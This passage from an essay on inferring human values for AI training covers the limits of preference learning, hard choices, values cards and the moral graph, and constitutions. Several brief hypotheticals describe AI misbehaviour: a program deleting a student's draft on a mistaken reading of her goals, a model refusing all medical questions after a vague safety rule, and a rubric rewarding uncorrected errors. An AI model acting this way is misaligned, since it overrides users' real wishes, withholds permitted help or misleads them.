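Standard RLHF and DPO set κ to 1 and b to 0 for everyone, which amounts to choosing the first row. Repeating the comparison can't show whether this choice is right.

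Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any goal is compatible with that behaviour, because the planner could ignore the goal and produce the same behaviour regardless. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any goal. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, the person might have a goal under which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

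When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, their only goal at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing.

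A sensible explanation of a person's behavior also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts to achieve the opposite of them. If −p is the planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives, then −p(−R) = p(R), which means both explanations predict the same behavior. They differ in length by only a few symbols, so simplicity hardly helps to decide between them.

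Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because describing human bias takes so much detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how large the effect is, and for whom. A critic could answer that people do combine goals with planning, so the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both, but this would not solve the problem of the mirror image.

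Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. A few such assumptions may be enough to work out someone's goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

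Shah and colleagues instead assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the person's goals are known in some of the tasks. Either of these added assumptions excludes the mirror image. In simulated navigation tasks, learning how the simulated person planned could recover goals better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network imitated the planning inexactly, which reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it.

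Other results are also mixed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, once its designers have specified which biases to look for. When the program had only a few actions to go on, several explanations often remained possible, much as they did for human observers. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that the way a person errs can even help reveal what they want, provided that the model of their errors is right. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people's impatience doesn't follow the standard exponential pattern, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to work out what would be best for them.

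Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the more principled assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, many biases look like reasonable shortcuts, and choices someone thought about for longer count as better evidence of what they want.

In the annotator example, assuming that she is roughly rational rules out the last two rows of the table, because in those rows she would be choosing against her own values 88% of the time. The first two rows remain, so developers who want to know whether she values flattery or merely has a weakness for it need to make another assumption or ask her.

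### Options that no scale can rank

Even an unbiased annotator may have no preference to report. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. If they had been equally good, any small improvement to one would have settled the matter, as one extra coin settles a choice between two equal piles. But being able to contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice. Options like these are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

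A utility function has no way to express this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. To see what happens in training, suppose that response A is frank and response B is comforting, and that annotators who can't rank them click at random. Response A+ is A with a typo corrected. It beats A 99% of the time, but annotators still can't rank it against B. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give these predictions:

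| Comparison | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A+ beats A | 99% | 81% |
| A+ beats B | 50% | 68% |
| B beats A | 50% | 68% |

The fit has produced a complete ranking with A+ at the top. If A+ and B start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the best policy makes A+ about 1,600 times as likely as B, so correcting a typo has determined whether the policy favors frankness or comfort.

The percentages don't prove that the responses are incommensurable, though. A forced choice records only which response each annotator picked, so the percentages would look the same if half the annotators firmly preferred frankness, half firmly preferred comfort, and nobody cared much about the typo.

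Annotation forms could include an "I can't rank these" button, as the 2017 form for the robot clips did, and developers could keep those answers instead of discarding them. Even with a separate score for each objective, someone still has to judge which conflicts are hard. Wang points out that a choice may be easy even when neither option is better on every objective, as between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

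A minority of philosophers think that hard choices are hard only because people lack information. If so, one score per response could be right in principle, even if annotators don't know what that score is. Many incommensurable choices also matter little. Wang can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona, and thinks it's fine to pick arbitrarily. But picking arbitrarily seems wrong for Sartre's student, and it would be odd for a chatbot to steer every such student towards the option that got 52% of clicks.

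### Values as what people pay attention to

To store values separately, developers need a definition that distinguishes values from other things. Edelman and colleagues propose to constrain the form of values and leave their content open, as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what they mean. For example, a system might accept a norm only if a community practises it, or accept a new value only if it corrects an error in an older one.

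Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) develop the proposal furthest in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

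Klingefjord and colleagues then ask what a person pays attention to when choosing by a value, and write the answers on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. "Honesty" covers several cards. One person looks at the limits of the evidence behind a claim, another at how the listener might misunderstand it, and a third at whether the words feel true to who they are. A chatbot could satisfy the first person with a careful hedge that the third would find evasive. An annotator who prefers "the more honest answer" could mean any of these kinds of honesty.

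### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

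A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the reply should take into account. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The chatbot turned the answers into a card that the participant could edit. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

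Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three stories each and judged whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" means the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns, so the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority judged the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

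To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by their links. Each value starts with the same score, say 1, and passes most of its total, say 85%, along its arrows. Suppose four values have arrows to A, A has an arrow to D, and three other values have arrows to X. A gets 1 + 4 × 0.85, or 4.4, D gets 1 + 0.85 × 4.4, or about 4.7, and X gets 1 + 3 × 0.85, or about 3.6. D comes first although only one arrow points to it, because everyone who judged A wiser than another value indirectly supports D.

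Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this gives expertise more weight without anyone choosing the experts. Among 60 participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, 22% produced the card "Informed Autonomy", making it the most common. The card rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

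About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% said they had gained respect for the others. The researchers showed people their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said theirs was in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues later described this as agreement that the process and the output were fair, but the question covered only the position of each person's own value. On every relevant survey question, the method scored higher than Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's written statements, did in two trials.

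Participants judged a card wise to apply to their own request about 38% of the time, whether it was written for that request or a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card written for a question about abortion suits one about homework equally well, it may also be too general to help much with either.

The moral graph also consists of comparisons, though participants compared values instead of responses. A majority vote decided each arrow, and PageRank turned the arrows into one score per value. Other signals can affect these comparisons too. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and want to replace the invented stories with real ones. Telling each story in reverse, from the supposedly wiser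 value to the other, would show how much of the agreement comes from the writing.

They left training a model for later work. One of their suggestions is to identify the context of each message, look up the leading value, and have annotators or a language model rate how well each response follows it. The ratings could then be used in ordinary RLHF. Annotators would answer a narrower question than "which is better?", and developers could trace each label to a stated value. But the cards separate values from slogans and tastes more reliably than from factual mistakes. An annotator who checks whether a response matches its confidence to the evidence can still believe an invented statistic.

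### Constitutions, specifications and rubrics

Developers already write values down. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using a list of principles, and developers train on its choices. Model specifications such as OpenAI's describe at greater length how a model should behave. Rubrics list criteria for a good answer that a grader can check one by one.

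Edelman and colleagues call constitutions, specifications and written tests of model behaviour "values-as-text", and find them too loose. Suppose a constitution requires a model to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which response is right, so the model falls back on patterns from its training. If developers then add "but be safe" after some accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions, and nobody can predict that change from how the model handled each principle alone.

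When people state their values as text, they can also include things that aren't values. When Anthropic and its partners asked the public for principles, the results included "The AI should be fun". People can submit slogans just as easily, and a system can't tell whether "Abolish the Police" expresses a considered view about safety or loyalty to a group. Rubrics have the same weakness. The scoring instructions for social harmony in the GPT-4o section rewarded a model for leaving factual errors uncorrected.

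Still, a text can state reasons and priorities, which an ordering can't. OpenAI's specification, for instance, ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' requests. Edelman and colleagues contrast plain text with law, which adds precedents and procedures for interpretation. Developers could add these to a constitution. Values cards are also text. In the demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 chose which cards applied and decided what they implied, so much still depended on its interpretation. The cards are more specific than "be helpful", and each comes with a context, but they differ from a detailed constitution mainly in degree.

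Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a vague instruction to be "good" or "wise" could work if the model has already learned enough from its training, but they object that nobody could then inspect which values it was using.

### Who decides, and at what cost

In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A contractor could compare about 200 pairs of robot clips in the time one values interview takes, though judging long texts takes longer. Developers can also test a reward model by checking how well it predicts choices left out of its training data, but the moral graph has no equivalent test yet. People's approval of the graph in the survey doesn't show that a model trained on it would behave as they want.

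Preferences also have a political advantage, because people can reject a response without justifying themselves. A thick model requires someone to define what counts as a value, and people whose concerns don't fit the definition may lose their say. In the abortion interviews, for example, Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as an ideological statement and ask what lies behind it. They report that participants with such views arrived at cards such as one about helping the girl find people with more life experience. Many who believe that abortion is murder would accept that advice and still believe it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from replacing a question about what is right with one about how to talk to somebody.

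In reply, Klingefjord and colleagues can point out that participants approved their own cards, and that those who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say the values expressed what they cared about. Preference training also involves some paternalism. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first, and few users knew. People can at least challenge a definition of value that anyone can read. This is a persuasive argument for openness, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who stands by their original statement and finds no place for it in the graph.

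People's statements about their values can mislead as much as their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. Answering interview questions is also behaviour, so their theorem applies, and inferring values from the answers requires an assumption about how sincere and self-aware people are. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a values card is somewhat harder to fake than a slogan, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to attend to.

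However, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and drafted the cards, and it can describe what an honest person attends to whether or not the participant is honest. Edelman and colleagues warn of this problem with values-as-text, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted.

A developer could use the two kinds of evidence to check each other. If someone's card lists frank criticism as something they want but they keep choosing praise, either the card is wrong or they are choosing in a way they might regret, and the developer could ask them which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. Those tasks would include writing a poem about an optimistic goldfish but not advising a girl who is considering an abortion.
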